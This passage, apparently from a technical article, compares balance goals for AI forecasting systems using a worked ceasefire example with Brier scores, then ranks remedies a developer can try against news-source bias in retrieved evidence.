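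Matching the proportions of expert opinion works better for factual questions that need specialist knowledge and won't have a clear outcome soon. If nearly all specialists think a drug doesn't work, giving its few supporters half the answer would mislead readers. But the experts quoted in the news are a selected group, and many may rely on the same study.

The natural goal for a forecast is accuracy against outcomes, which doesn't require anyone to decide what the sides are or who counts as an expert. However, outcomes arrive late, and rare events provide few of them. Market prices are available sooner but can be biased themselves, as they seemed to be in the Ukraine audit.

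These goals conflict in the ceasefire example. Suppose the true chance of collapse is 20%, and two of five analysts expect a collapse.

| Goal | Share of the answer about a collapse | Expected Brier score if a reader takes that share as the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 50% | 0.25 |
| Proportion of experts | 40% | 0.20 |
| Accuracy against outcomes | 20% | 0.16 |

Counting how many experts predict a collapse can also understate the risk. If all five analysts thought the ceasefire had a 30% chance of collapsing, none of them would predict a collapse, and a summary of their predictions would make the ceasefire look completely safe. Asking experts for probabilities avoids this.

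Equal space can mean an even split of documents or an even split of answers. Zhao et al. and Kim et al. found that a model that already favors one side may need an uneven set of documents to split its answers evenly. Such a system would look biased to a user who inspected its sources but fair to one who counted its answers.

A system can avoid much of the conflict by answering each part of a question separately. If a user asks "Will parliament pass the housing bill, and should it?", the system can give a probability that the bill will pass, report how economists expect it to affect rents, and set out the arguments about whether it is fair. A developer can later check the probability against the vote. Using equal numbers of articles for and against the bill would suit the discussion of fairness but could distort the probability.

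### Which remedies to try first

A developer of a forecasting system can sensibly start with easy changes that add information and leave changes that remove it until last. The developer should add one remedy at a time, because two remedies for the same bias can overcorrect it. For example, a base-rate prompt and a median might each lower forecasts that are too high, but using both could make them too low.

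1. **Show the sources and the spread.** This doesn't change the forecast, and the records it requires help the developer test everything else.
2. **Add base rates and official records.** They fill a gap in the news that later steps can't repair.
3. **Tell the model to start from the base rate.** This takes a few sentences, but it should come after the data so that the model doesn't have to guess the rate.
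4. **Run opposed and neutral queries.** They cost a few more searches, and their artificial balance is less likely to mislead a model that already has a base rate.
5. **Add outside sources where an audit finds a lean.** Checking new outlets takes work, possibly in several languages, and the measured benefit in the Ukraine audit was small.
6. **Make separate forecasts.** These multiply the number of model calls. They should serve first as a warning, and the median should replace the joint forecast only if it scores better on resolved questions.
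7. **Use quotas or offset the model's lean.** These need reliable labels, and offsetting also needs new measurements for each model. They suit contested questions better than forecasts, so a system that mainly answers questions about policy should try them earlier.
8. **Delete doubtful passages.** On ordinary days this mostly removes genuine news, including some of the newest. A developer with good reason to expect deliberate fakes may still decide to use it sooner.
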